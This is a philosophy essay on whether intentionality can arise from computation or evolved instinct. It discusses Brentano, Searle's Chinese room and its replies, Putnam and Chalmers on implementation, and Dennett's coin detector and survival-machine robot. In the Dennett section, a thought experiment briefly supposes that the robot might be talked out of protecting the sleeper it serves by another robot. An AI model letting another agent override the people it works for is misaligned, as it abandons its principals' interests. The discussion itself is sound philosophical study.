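# Can intentionality arise from computation? Instinct, goals and the grounding of intent in evolved and computational systems

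## What it means to ask where intentionality comes from

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. The belief that it is raining has this property because it is about the rain. Hopes, memories, sentences and maps have it too. Most things don't. An iceberg, to use an example from Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987), isn't about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs. The term is medieval, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the German philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. Much of the later dispute is about where intentionality comes from. Human thoughts seem to be about things without anyone having to interpret them, whereas a road sign is about the bend ahead only because people put it there and read it. Philosophers disagree about whether a mechanical process, either an instinct that evolution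 shaped or a program running on a machine, is more like the thought or the sign in this respect.

"Intentionality" is easy to confuse with "intention", which has a narrower meaning. Suppose Maria hears the rain, believes that it is raining, and decides to take an umbrella. Her belief is about the weather and doesn't commit her to doing anything, whereas her intention is about taking the umbrella and commits her to doing so. Both states have intentionality because both are about something. Intentions are just one example of it, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, adds that they are no more essential to it than beliefs are.

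People who ask whether computation or instinct could give rise to intentionality and to intent are therefore asking two questions at once. The first is whether a state in a frog's eye or a computer's memory can be about anything. The second is whether the frog or the computer can aim at anything. Answering the second requires answering the first, because an intention has to be an intention to do something in particular, which philosophers call its content. A state's content is what the state is about, and so determines what would make a belief true or an intention satisfied. The first question does not depend on the second, because a creature could in principle keep an accurate record of the weather and want nothing.

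### Brentano's problem

If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, Caesar must exist. The people we love usually exist too, but people also love Anna Karenina and admire Sherlock Holmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives these examples along with a 1911 passage in which Brentano points out that the person thinking must exist, but the object of the thought need not. Thinking of something looks like a relation, but other relations require both things related to exist, so Brentano suggested calling it "quasi-relational".

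In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned the puzzle into an argument against physical accounts of aboutness. He argued that a physical relation holds only between things that exist. The sun can shine on a garden only if there is a sun and a garden. But a thought can be about Santa Claus, who doesn't exist, so aboutness is not a physical relation between a thought and its object. The argument is often attributed to Brentano, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, it is more properly Chisholm's. According to Moran (2013), in *Intentionality*, Brentano held in 1874 that the object of a thought lies within the act of thinking, and the modern debate over whether natural science can account for aboutness was not his concern.

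Dennett and Haugeland reject the suggestion that a thought about Santa is about the idea of Santa, which does exist. They point out that someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea cannot be what he wants. The suggestion also fails for ordinary objects, since a person who believes that London is crowded believes it of the city. Treating thoughts about unicorns as made up of thoughts about horses and horns, which do exist, is more promising, but it leaves the thought about horses unexplained. It also has well-known difficulties, one being that even a very simple representation might turn out to stand for nothing.

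Another odd feature of aboutness is that a state's content depends on how the state presents its object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anyone thinks. But a man who doesn't know this can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. A theory of content therefore has to explain more than which thing a state is linked to.

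Chisholm's argument rules out the simplest physical account, on which a thought is about an object because it is physically connected to it, but it rules out little else. A lock is a physical object, and it determines which key would open it even if nobody ever cuts that key. A thought might get its content in a similarly indirect way, perhaps from its history or from its place among other states. Most recent philosophers have expected some account of this kind to succeed. Speaks quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the standard view: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else."

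### Derived, original and intrinsic

An encyclopedia contains information about Napoleon because people who had beliefs about him wrote it in a language that other people can read. Without any writers, readers or language, it would be only paper with ink on it. Dennett and Haugeland use this example to illustrate *derived intentionality*, the aboutness that a thing gets from other minds that design, use or interpret it.

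A reader might learn from the encyclopedia that Napoleon lived in exile on Elba. She got the information from the book, but on the ordinary view her belief would be about Napoleon even if nobody else interpreted it or knew she held it. It has *original intentionality*, which is aboutness that does not come from the aboutness of something else. Some intentionality must be original, according to one short argument, because if everything borrowed its aboutness, there would be nothing to borrow it from. The argument does not settle which things have original intentionality, and there is no agreement about that.

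Dennett and Haugeland then imagine the whole encyclopedia inside a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might take the machine for a person. Anyone who knew how it worked would probably call it a tool, and say its answers are about Napoleon in just the way the old volumes were. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument", which seems right. The conclusion may well be true of this machine, but the example gives no reason why every machine must be the same. Some philosophers, including Dennett, deny the original/derived distinction altogether. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) disputes that denial for the contents of thoughts.

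*Intrinsic intentionality* is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Many writers use "original" and "intrinsic" interchangeably, which is often harmless, but intentionality can be original without being intrinsic. For example, there could be a community in which a remark or a thought has content only because the members interpret one another as saying and thinking such things. No single remark or thought would then have its content intrinsically. But the practice as a whole would not get its content from anything outside it, so its intentionality would be original. *Intentionality and the Problem of Transcendental Friction*, a 2014 book chapter, defends the related position that content belongs to a whole system of connected contents and no item has any by itself.

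Philosophers also call a property "intrinsic" when it depends only on what is inside a thing, as its shape does. Original aboutness need not be intrinsic in that sense either. If content depends partly on history, two creatures could be exact physical copies of each other and still have thoughts about different things, even if no one interprets those thoughts.

### Computation and what it leaves out

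*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) describes a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is like a game, with tokens, a starting position, and rules about which moves are legal. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg that was jumped. Nothing else about the pegs matters, so marbles would do as well. Haugeland describes a second game, played with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes marked with letters and numbers, that looks nothing like peg solitaire but is formally the same game, because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. Automating a formal system means building a device that makes the moves by itself. *Computation*, then, is the transformation of states by rules that depend on the states' form and not on their meaning.

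Such a device can still do arithmetic and prove theorems. Logicians choose rules that never lead from true formulas to a false one, given a fixed way of reading the symbols. A machine that starts from truths and follows those rules mechanically will print only truths. As Haugeland puts it, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax is form and semantics is meaning.

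The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a form of computation. On this view, to have a belief or a desire is to stand in a certain relation to symbols in the brain, which have both a form and a meaning. Reasoning transforms those symbols by rules that depend only on their form, but the transformations also fit what the symbols mean.

The theory is attractive because a machine can follow rules without anyone inside it to understand them. Older accounts of reasoning seemed to need a little person in the head who understood the thoughts and applied the rules to them, and that person's thinking then had to be explained too. Even Horst (1996), whose book *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* attacks the theory, acknowledged that the computational approach had become perhaps the dominant one in the study of the mind.

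But rules that operate on the form of signs do not settle what the signs mean. Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of familiar signs, among them "=5=1÷". If "=" stands for nine, "5" for "divided by", "1" for "equals" and "÷" for eight, the string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, which is false. If "=" instead stands for one, "5" for "plus" and "÷" for two, while "1" still stands for "equals", the same string means 1 + 1 = 2. There are fifteen signs in all and over a trillion ways of assigning the usual meanings to them, and nothing in the signs themselves makes one assignment better than another.

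Haugeland thought some readings were better than others. Most of the trillion readings yield gibberish, and a key that turns the whole output into true equations is rare. Anyone who has such a key can use arithmetic to predict how an unfinished string will end. He took this as evidence of a genuine connection between the signs and the numbers.

That answer rules out the silly readings, but more than one sensible reading can remain. Take an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if high voltage stands for "false", and its behavior is correct on either reading. A deeper worry is whether a reading that makes sense of a machine's output shows what its symbols mean, or only what somebody could use them to mean. In a 2011 preface, Horst stood by his claim that symbolic representation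 cannot explain the intentional properties of mental states. One can accept that claim and still think the mind computes, but the symbols' meaning would have to come from somewhere else, such as their causes or the history of the system that uses them.

### Functions and malfunctions

Explaining intentionality by its history requires a notion from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists call pumping its function and the noise a by-product, although the same muscle produces both. One explanation of the difference is that hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, whereas the noise did not. A *selected function* is the effect for which selection kept a trait.

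Function has been hard to define exactly. Larry Wright proposed in 1976 that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. But when a man grips a live electric pole, the current runs through him because of his grip, and he may be unable to let go because of the current. His grip then meets both conditions, yet nobody would say that its function is to conduct electricity. A heart too diseased to pump fails the first condition, though pumping is surely still its function. Karen Neander's 1991 definition avoids both problems. It says that an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

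The rival notion is *causal role*, which is what a part now contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping has a causal role in circulation, but thumping also has one in doctors' capacity to diagnose heart disease, so which effect counts as a function depends on which capacity an investigator wants to explain. A more serious problem for a theory of error is that causal role leaves no room for malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping contributes nothing to circulation, so it no longer has the causal role it might be failing to perform. One could call it abnormal compared with other hearts, but that standard is an average, which an epidemic of heart disease would change. Selected function depends on what ancestral hearts did, which stays the same whatever happens to this one, so a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping and can be said to malfunction.

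The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cautions about this standard. First, it is descriptive, so it implies nothing about what a heart morally ought to do. Second, selected functions can explain original intentionality only if they do not depend on anyone's purposes. A trackpad has the function of moving a cursor because a designer intended it to, so its function presupposes a mind. Talk of what "Mother Nature" wanted must therefore be figurative, or the explanation would be circular.

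### Error and the crude causal theory

Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street at dusk and take it for a cat. You are in a state that represents cats, but its target this time is a piece of paper. This mismatch between content and target is *misrepresentation*, and most theories require that a representation be capable of it. If applying your cat state to paper or to a dog would not be a mistake, it is hard to see how the state is about cats.

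This requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The simplest account of content in physical terms is the crude causal theory, on which a state is about whatever causes it. Your cat state is about cats because cats cause it. But the windblown paper caused it too, so by the same rule the state is about cats or windblown paper, and you made no mistake. Anything else that seems to trigger the state wrongly also becomes part of its content, so on this theory no such state is ever wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the content.

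The obvious remedy is to count only some of the causes, and Speaks lists several attempts. Robert Stalnaker appealed to what would cause the state under ideal conditions. But conditions that are ideal for seeing a cat are poor for seeing a glow-worm, so it seems we must know what a state is about before we can say which conditions are ideal for it. Fred Dretske's early theory counted only what went along with the state while the creature was learning to use it. But windblown paper would have triggered the state during that period too, had any blown past. Fodor proposed that the wrong causes depend on the right ones: paper triggers the cat state only because cats do, while cats would trigger it even if paper never did. This sorts the example correctly but doesn't explain why the dependence runs in that direction. Another family of theories, teleosemantics, uses selected function to decide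 which causes count.

The disjunction problem is a case of *content indeterminacy*, which arises whenever the facts that a theory uses to fix a state's content fit several contents equally well. When a cat causes a state, a cat-shaped surface and a pattern of light on the retina also cause it, so the causal chain does not determine that the state is about the cat.

Anyone who credits a frog, a goose or a program with thoughts or aims of its own therefore has three questions to answer. First, can the state be wrong, and by whose standard? A misprint in an encyclopedia is wrong by its readers' standard, but original intentionality needs a standard that would hold without readers. Second, is there a fact about what the state is about, or only a choice among equally useful descriptions? Third, does the content explain what the system does? A computer applies its rules according to form, and if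 form accounts for every step, it is not obvious what meaning adds to the explanation.

A further question, relevant to intention in particular, is whether behaviour changes when its result loses its value. A thermostat will keep correcting the temperature of an empty house all winter, but its owner will turn it down once she remembers that nobody is home.

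## Searle's Chinese room and whether a program can be enough

A computer manipulates symbols according to their form, and form alone doesn't determine what they mean. The American philosopher John Searle used this point in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to argue that running a program is never enough by itself to give a machine understanding, or any other state with intentionality.

Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and that its program explains how human minds work. He did not object to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the argument also counts against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. The argument applies most directly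 to the computational theory of mind, which is a kind of functionalism.

### The man with the rulebook

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people infer that he didn't. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine understood the story.

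Searle imagines doing a computer program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with three batches of writing in Chinese, which he can't read. He also has rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by their shapes alone, and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also ask him about stories in English, and he answers those questions equally well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything the program could give a computer, so a computer running the program wouldn't understand the Chinese stories either.

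SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, breaks the argument into steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for operating on symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have contents. Their states are about things.
3. Form is not sufficient by itself for content.
4. So running a program is not sufficient by itself for having a mind.

Searle denies only that running the right program is enough by itself to make something think. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He even allows that digital computers can think, since the brain is one under a loose enough definition.

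The argument depends mostly on the third premise. SIUE treats it as a logical truth because one formal system can have infinitely many interpretations, as Haugeland's string of signs had over a trillion. But this shows only that rules considered in the abstract don't determine a meaning. A machine that runs the rules is a physical object with a history and surroundings, and perhaps anything able to run certain very complicated rules would also have contents. The room is supposed to rule this out by being a case in which the program runs without any understanding. Most of the replies dispute whether it is such a case.

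### Could the whole room understand?

According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system made up of him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system can't understand it either, since it is just a part of him.

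That last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a small brick does in a large wall. The brick example doesn't show that understanding could work this way. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, a 1990 defence of the view that minds are computational, tries to show that it could by making the two systems easier to tell apart. Suppose the man believes in democracy and knows little about China, while the answers he writes in Chinese express communist opinions and a detailed knowledge of Chinese life. Dyer thinks two minds would then be using one brain. If so, the English speaker's sincere report that he understands no Chinese would be evidence about only one of them.

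Programmers are familiar with this kind of arrangement. Dyer describes a program, written in Lisp, that answers English questions about the Lisp programming language. Asked what the command CAR does, the program replies that it returns the first element of a list. The Lisp interpreter carries out every step of the program, but typing the same question directly into the interpreter produces only an error message. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, makes a similar point about the original room. It contains two causal systems, one in the man's brain and one in the marks on paper that he keeps updating. Chalmers says that if minds come from causal organisation, we should expect two minds.

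Dyer also applies Searle's reasoning to us. Suppose scientists discover that a tiny, intelligent creature has always controlled your neurons, looking up each one's inputs in a book and setting its outputs accordingly, with no idea what any of this is for. You would hardly conclude that you had never understood English. Searle could agree, since you would still have a brain made of real neurons, which might supply whatever the room lacks. But he could then no longer treat the ignorance of whoever carries out the steps as proof that nothing understands.

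Searle also says that the systems reply begs the question, because the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. He is correct. Dyer and Chalmers show that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, but they don't show that anything in the room understands Chinese.

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) tries to supply the missing argument by asking what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers. No finite book can list the answers to infinitely many such questions, so the rulebook must contain a general method of multiplying. Even a finite list can be too long to write down. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries,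 whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

Choi makes the contrast precise by defining a system's intelligence density as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description. A lookup table's description grows with every answer added to it, so its density falls towards zero. The description of a method for multiplying stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit. Choi says such a system *knows* multiplication. He concludes that Searle's third premise is false wherever a standard of correctness can be specified, because the right arrangement of steps is then enough to produce correct outputs.

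This is a useful correction to the idea of a man looking up ready-made replies. But Searle had already granted that the outputs would be correct, and calling them correct assumes a reading of the symbols, as with the electronic gate that computes "and" on one reading and "or" on another. Choi also remarks that somebody had to understand Chinese to write the rulebook, which makes the book seem like the encyclopedia whose information about Napoleon came from its authors. He leaves the origin of intentionality for separate treatment, so his argument addresses what the room can do, but not whether its symbols mean anything apart from us.

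### The robot and the dictionary

Perhaps the Chinese symbols mean nothing to the man because he has no access to what they stand for. The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things such as hamburgers as well as to one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, according to which a word stands for a thing partly because of causal connections between them.

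Searle says that people who make this reply already accept his main point, that operating on symbols isn't enough. He also thinks that adding a camera and legs doesn't help. He imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He says that neither he nor the robot has any of the relevant intentional states.

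Searle is right that the robot reply makes a concession. If the reply works, strong AI as he defined it is false, because the program needs the right connections to the world. Many people who hope to explain minds by computation could accept that. His second answer is weaker, because the camera and motors are outside the man in the room. The man is again only part of the system, and he can no longer memorise the rest.

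The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad built on this last point. He accepted Searle's argument about the man who memorises the program, and asked what would have to be added to a computer to give its symbols meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in other Chinese words could follow the definitions forever without finding out what any of them was about. Harnad called the task of getting out of this circle *symbol grounding*. A symbol needs some connection to the things it stands for that doesn't go through other symbols.

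Harnad proposed that some symbols get their meaning from a capacity to pick out things by their sensory features, and that others get theirs by combining these. For example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". As Dyer reports, Harnad thought this capacity required transducers, devices that convert one form of energy into another, such as a light-sensitive cell that turns light into electrical impulses. Searle's man can carry out any calculation in his head, but he can't turn light into electricity by calculating, so a grounded system has a part that he cannot memorise. Harnad also wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation, with a "Total Turing Test" in which a robot also has to recognise objects and act on them.

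Dyer thinks none of this is necessary. A program can link its word for "chair" to internal representations of legs, wood and splinters that are related to each other as the real things are. A programmer could even simulate the robot, the room and the signals from the robot's eyes, without any real transducers. Dyer also argues that typed questions can already test a machine's knowledge of the physical world. He suggests asking how an apple feels when you rub it against your cheek, or how much of the left side of your face you can reach with your right hand by putting it behind your neck.

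A clever enough set of questions might well reveal whether a machine's internal model of chairs is any good, but a resemblance in structure doesn't explain why the model is about chairs. Haugeland's domino game had exactly the same structure as peg solitaire, and the dominoes weren't about pegs. The simulated robot has a similar problem, because a stretch of computer memory causes its chair state. If grounding depends on causes, the state is connected to that memory and not to any furniture. Dyer says only that the robot would be grounded in its simulated environment, which is a weaker claim than that its words mean what ours do.

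Harnad's proposal is incomplete too. Sensors connect a symbol to the world, but they don't solve the disjunction problem, because a horse detector will also respond to some ponies at dusk. Sensors do address the complaint about the dictionary, which critics later raised about language models that learn only from text.

### The wall that runs a word processor

The Chinese room argument assumes that computers operate on symbols. Ten years later, Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that he should never have granted this. He explained in The New York Review of Books that the Chinese room showed that symbols don't have their meaning intrinsically, while the new argument is meant to show that physical things aren't intrinsically symbols.

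Inside a computer there are only voltages, which engineers treat as 0s and 1s. They could have used cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons instead. Searle contrasts this with a carburettor, which can be brass or steel but has to produce a particular physical effect, and this limits what it can be made from. A computer needs only parts that someone can treat as symbols, so being a symbol is more like being a chair than like having mass. A rock may have the shape of a chair, but it doesn't function as one until someone uses it or regards it as a chair.

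If Searle is right, computation can't be the original source of intentionality. A process would be a computation only because an observer interpreted it as one, and the observer's own intentionality would have to come from somewhere else. Putting the observer inside the head would bring back the little person that the computational theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Some philosophers hope to get rid of this inner observer by dividing its work into simpler and simpler tasks, until all that remains is a switch that flips between 0 and 1. Searle replies that the switch only flips between two physical states, which someone still has to interpret as 0 and 1.

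His famous illustration is the wall behind his desk. On the textbook definition of computation, he claimed, the wall was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He didn't say how to find the pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a recipe in 1988 that Chalmers examines in detail. Take a program that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute for seven minutes:

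A B A B A B A

Over the same seven minutes, the wall is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can call its conditions in successive minutes w1 to w7. If we define state *a* as being in w1, w3, w5 or w7, and state *b* as being in w2, w4 or w6, the wall goes through *a b a b a b a*, which matches the program step by step. We can do the same for a whole session of word processing by listing the program's successive states and pairing each with the wall's condition at the time.

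Chalmers finds two faults in this. One is that the wall's sequence isn't reliable. If someone had opened a window in the third minute, the molecules would have moved differently and the wall might never have reached w4. The more serious fault is that the pairing covers only the keys the user actually pressed, while a program also determines what would have happened if she had done something else. If she had pressed delete after typing "cat", the word processor would have shown "ca", but nothing in the wall corresponds to the delete key.

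A program's rules have the form "in state *S*, given input *I*, go to state *S′* and produce output *O*". On Chalmers's account, a physical system runs the program only if its states, inputs and outputs can be matched to the program's so that every rule holds. A rule holds if being in a state matched to *S* and receiving an input matched to *I* would cause the system to enter a state matched to *S′* and produce an output matched to *O*. This must be true even for combinations of state and input that never occur.

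Chalmers then finds ways around his own condition. If a program takes no input, any object that contains a clock and a dial will satisfy the condition for it. If the program does take input, any such object that also records every input and gives the right outputs will satisfy it. Under this condition, a machine that always prints zero would also be running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero regardless.

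To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the system's state to have separate parts, in different places, that affect one another in the way the program specifies. This requirement still allows some absurd systems, but only ones that could never exist. In his example, a system with three parts triples in size at every step, and after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. He thinks these systems shouldn't count either, but admits he doesn't know exactly what rule excludes them.

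*Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (Bishop, 2002) argues that a weaker version of Putnam's result still holds, namely that over a limited time every open physical system goes through a sequence of states that matches one particular run of a program. Bishop is concerned with feelings and visual experiences, and it does seem odd that whether you are in pain now could depend on a part of your brain that isn't doing anything. The objection is much less persuasive for aboutness, because whether a state is about cats plausibly depends on what would and wouldn't trigger it, including things that never appear.

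Chalmers has a good answer to the wall example. But Preston points out that Searle considered another argument more fundamental, that computation depends on syntax and syntax depends on an observer. Searle himself thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He thought this wouldn't matter, because the few remaining objects would still be computers only relative to someone who treated their states as symbols.

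The disagreement between Searle and Chalmers is now narrower than it looks. Searle allows that we could discover a pattern of events in the brain with the same structure as a running program, and denies only that the pattern would amount to computing. Chalmers doesn't need to call it computing, because his view requires only that some objects really have the causal organisation that a program describes, and that minds might depend on this organisation.

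Searle would reply that such patterns explain nothing. His word processor simulated a typewriter well, and nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing software. This example is a fair warning against assuming that the brain works like a program just because the program imitates it, but it doesn't show that organisation never explains anything. You can explain how a clock keeps time by describing how its gears turn one another, without mentioning which metal they are made of.

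In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (The Brains Blog, 2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini outlines another account of computation that doesn't need an observer. He says a mechanism computes if one of its functions is to transform physical variables according to a rule that responds to differences between their parts, as when a machine sorts strings of letters alphabetically. By a function he means a contribution to the goals of organisms, which depends on what the mechanism can do now, whereas a selected function depends on its history. A laptop computes because it serves its users' goals, and a brain may compute because it serves the goals of the animal it belongs to. The wall may serve someone's goals by holding up the roof, but it doesn't do so by transforming strings. No one has to interpret the brain for it to compute, and Piccinini thinks this must be so if minds are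 computational, because otherwise each mind would need another mind to interpret it.

Critics have asked whether computing can be a function, because a function like pumping blood requires a particular kind of material, while computing is supposed to be possible in almost any medium. *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2022) tries to resolve this tension in favour of Piccinini's account, while Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the account fails.

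Even if the account succeeds, it does little to support strong AI. A machine can alphabetise meaningless strings, and Piccinini deliberately separates whether something computes from what, if anything, its states represent. When a reader of the blog asked whether computing is enough for a mind, he answered that it isn't even close. His account also begins with organisms that have goals, so it can't use computation to explain how anything came to have them.

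### Causal powers and consciousness

If a program isn't enough, something else must explain why Searle understands English. He thinks the biology of the brain causes understanding, roughly as a leaf causes photosynthesis, a position called *biological naturalism*. He accepts that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and that an artificial brain that duplicated the relevant causes would also understand. But he thinks copying the brain's formal structure isn't enough. To test the case of a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, he imagines a man doing the same job by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand, since a computer simulation of a rainstorm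 doesn't get anyone wet.

Dyer answers that a simulated storm lacks the wind and water that real storms are made of, whereas thinking may consist in patterns that many materials could produce, just as a Gothic church can be built of clay or plastic bricks. He adds that the patterns must come from the right causal structure, so a video of a thinking machine's display wouldn't think. Each side has picked a comparison that suits it, since simulated rain isn't wet but a simulated calculator does give you the sum. We can't tell which of these understanding resembles without already knowing what understanding is.

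Searle's biological naturalism holds that anything able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He describes this as a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it, but it gives no way of finding out whether a given machine has those powers. The powers might be the causal organisation that Chalmers has in mind. Searle would object that the water pipes have that organisation and don't understand, but this objection relies on the same intuition about the man and his equipment that the systems reply calls into question.

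Searle later connected intentionality with consciousness, arguing in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that an unconscious state can have intentionality only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Some recent defenders of biological naturalism focus on consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argued in 2025 that computation is probably not enough for consciousness, which he thinks may depend on being alive. This supports Searle's conclusion about intentionality only if intentionality requires consciousness, which many philosophers don't accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who rejects the link could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be conscious without understanding any language.

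A closely related view, *phenomenal intentionality*, holds that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. When you see a lemon on a table, what the experience is like seems to settle that it presents something yellow and oval in front of you, without anyone having to interpret it. The view also offers a reply to one kind of content indeterminacy, because you seem to see a lemon and not a pattern of light on your retina. On this view, a computer could have thoughts of its own only if running it produced experiences, and a perfect command of Chinese would not show that it did.

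The main objection is that many states appear to have content without being conscious. A woman who is sound asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Defenders can say that her belief is about Paris because of the conscious thought it would produce if she woke up and someone asked her. This is reasonable for beliefs, but other states can't become conscious. Your visual system registers small differences between the images in your two eyes and uses them to judge distance. You can't become aware of these measurements, yet psychologists explain how you see depth by saying what the measurements represent.

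Searle rejects explanations of this sort. He says that the visual system by itself computes nothing, and that there are only biological processes that end in a conscious experience. This view has trouble explaining error. When two flat pictures in a stereoscope look like a solid scene, the natural explanation is that an early stage of vision has got the distances wrong. Searle can attribute the error only to the final experience. But suppose the same early stage made the same mistake in an animal that had no experiences, and caused it to jump at something out of reach. If the state of that early stage would still be wrong about the distance, then something other than experience can set a standard of correctness, and one obvious alternative is the state's function.

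## Dennett's coin detector and the robot that guards its maker

A function can set a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's experience, but some functions come from designers. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, that is a mistake of a sort, but only because people put the alarm there to warn them of fires. Dennett thinks our own mistakes are more like this than we suppose. He argues for this with a vending machine's coin detector and then with an imaginary robot, and concludes that if machines have only derived intentionality, so do people.

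### A quarter in Panama

Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine, built in the United States, with a part that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. When the part accepts a coin, it is in a physical state they call Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and some good quarters don't. The laws of physics explain these cases and the usual ones equally well. A slug with the right weight, thickness, diameter and metal will produce Q as reliably as a quarter does, and nothing in the physics makes one a success and the other a failure. The part detects quarters, rather than quarters-or-slugs, only because the people who build, own and use the machine want quarters.

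Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart, though they look different. In Panama the part is useful because it accepts quarter-balboas, and a US quarter is now a slug. If a US quarter puts the part into Q, that is now a mistake, though it was correct before the move and nobody has changed anything inside the machine.

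It is less clear when the change happens. The part may have accepted US quarters for ten years before it receives its first quarter-balboa. Dennett's answer follows Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content rests on selected function. If the holder of the Pepsi franchise in Panama chose the part because it could detect quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly. If the part arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though its later responses will begin to mean something once somebody sees that the part is useful and starts using it.

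Few people would object to any of this, because few people think a vending machine has thoughts. When Dennett suggested the example in a discussion with Fodor, Fodor said it was irrelevant, because he agreed with Searle that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett realised that this was where they disagreed, because he thought the same rules applied to people.

Dennett's human example is a man called Jones who travels to a planet inhabited by "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones sees one and, we would say, takes it for a horse. Fodor and Searle think there must be a fact about whether he has mistaken a schmorse for a horse or correctly recognised a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks that once we have described Jones's history, surroundings and what he is now disposed to do, there may be nothing left to find out.

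The coin detector doesn't establish this by itself. It shows that a state's meaning can change while its inner workings stay the same, and many people who believe in original intentionality already accept that about thoughts. Dennett also needs a reason to think that our states get their meaning the same way the coin detector's do.

### The sleeper and the survival machine

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You can hibernate in a capsule until 2401, but the capsule will need power and protection for four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could put it in a fixed building near water and sunlight, but the building couldn't move out of the way if somebody ran a freeway through the site, as they may. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around. Dennett points out that this is roughly the difference between plants, which stay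 in one place, and animals, which move.

Because you will be asleep, the robot must find energy, notice dangers early and plan how to avoid them without your help. If other people have built similar robots, yours will compete with them for fuel and have to work out when an alliance would help. It will set itself new goals as its circumstances change, and some of its projects could last a century. Another robot might talk it out of protecting you. It will also keep track of its own internal states and be able to tell others what it thinks those states mean.

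Anyone who thinks that no artifact can have more than derived intentionality must say that this robot only behaves as if it planned and decided. Dennett replies that we are in the robot's position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes, which can't act quickly or intelligently in their own interests. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If something exists because it serves the interests of something else, its intentionality is only derived, however sophisticated it is.
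2. The robot exists because it serves the sleeper's interests, so its intentionality is only derived.
3. Human beings exist because our ancestors' bodies served the interests of their genes.
4. So human intentionality is only derived.

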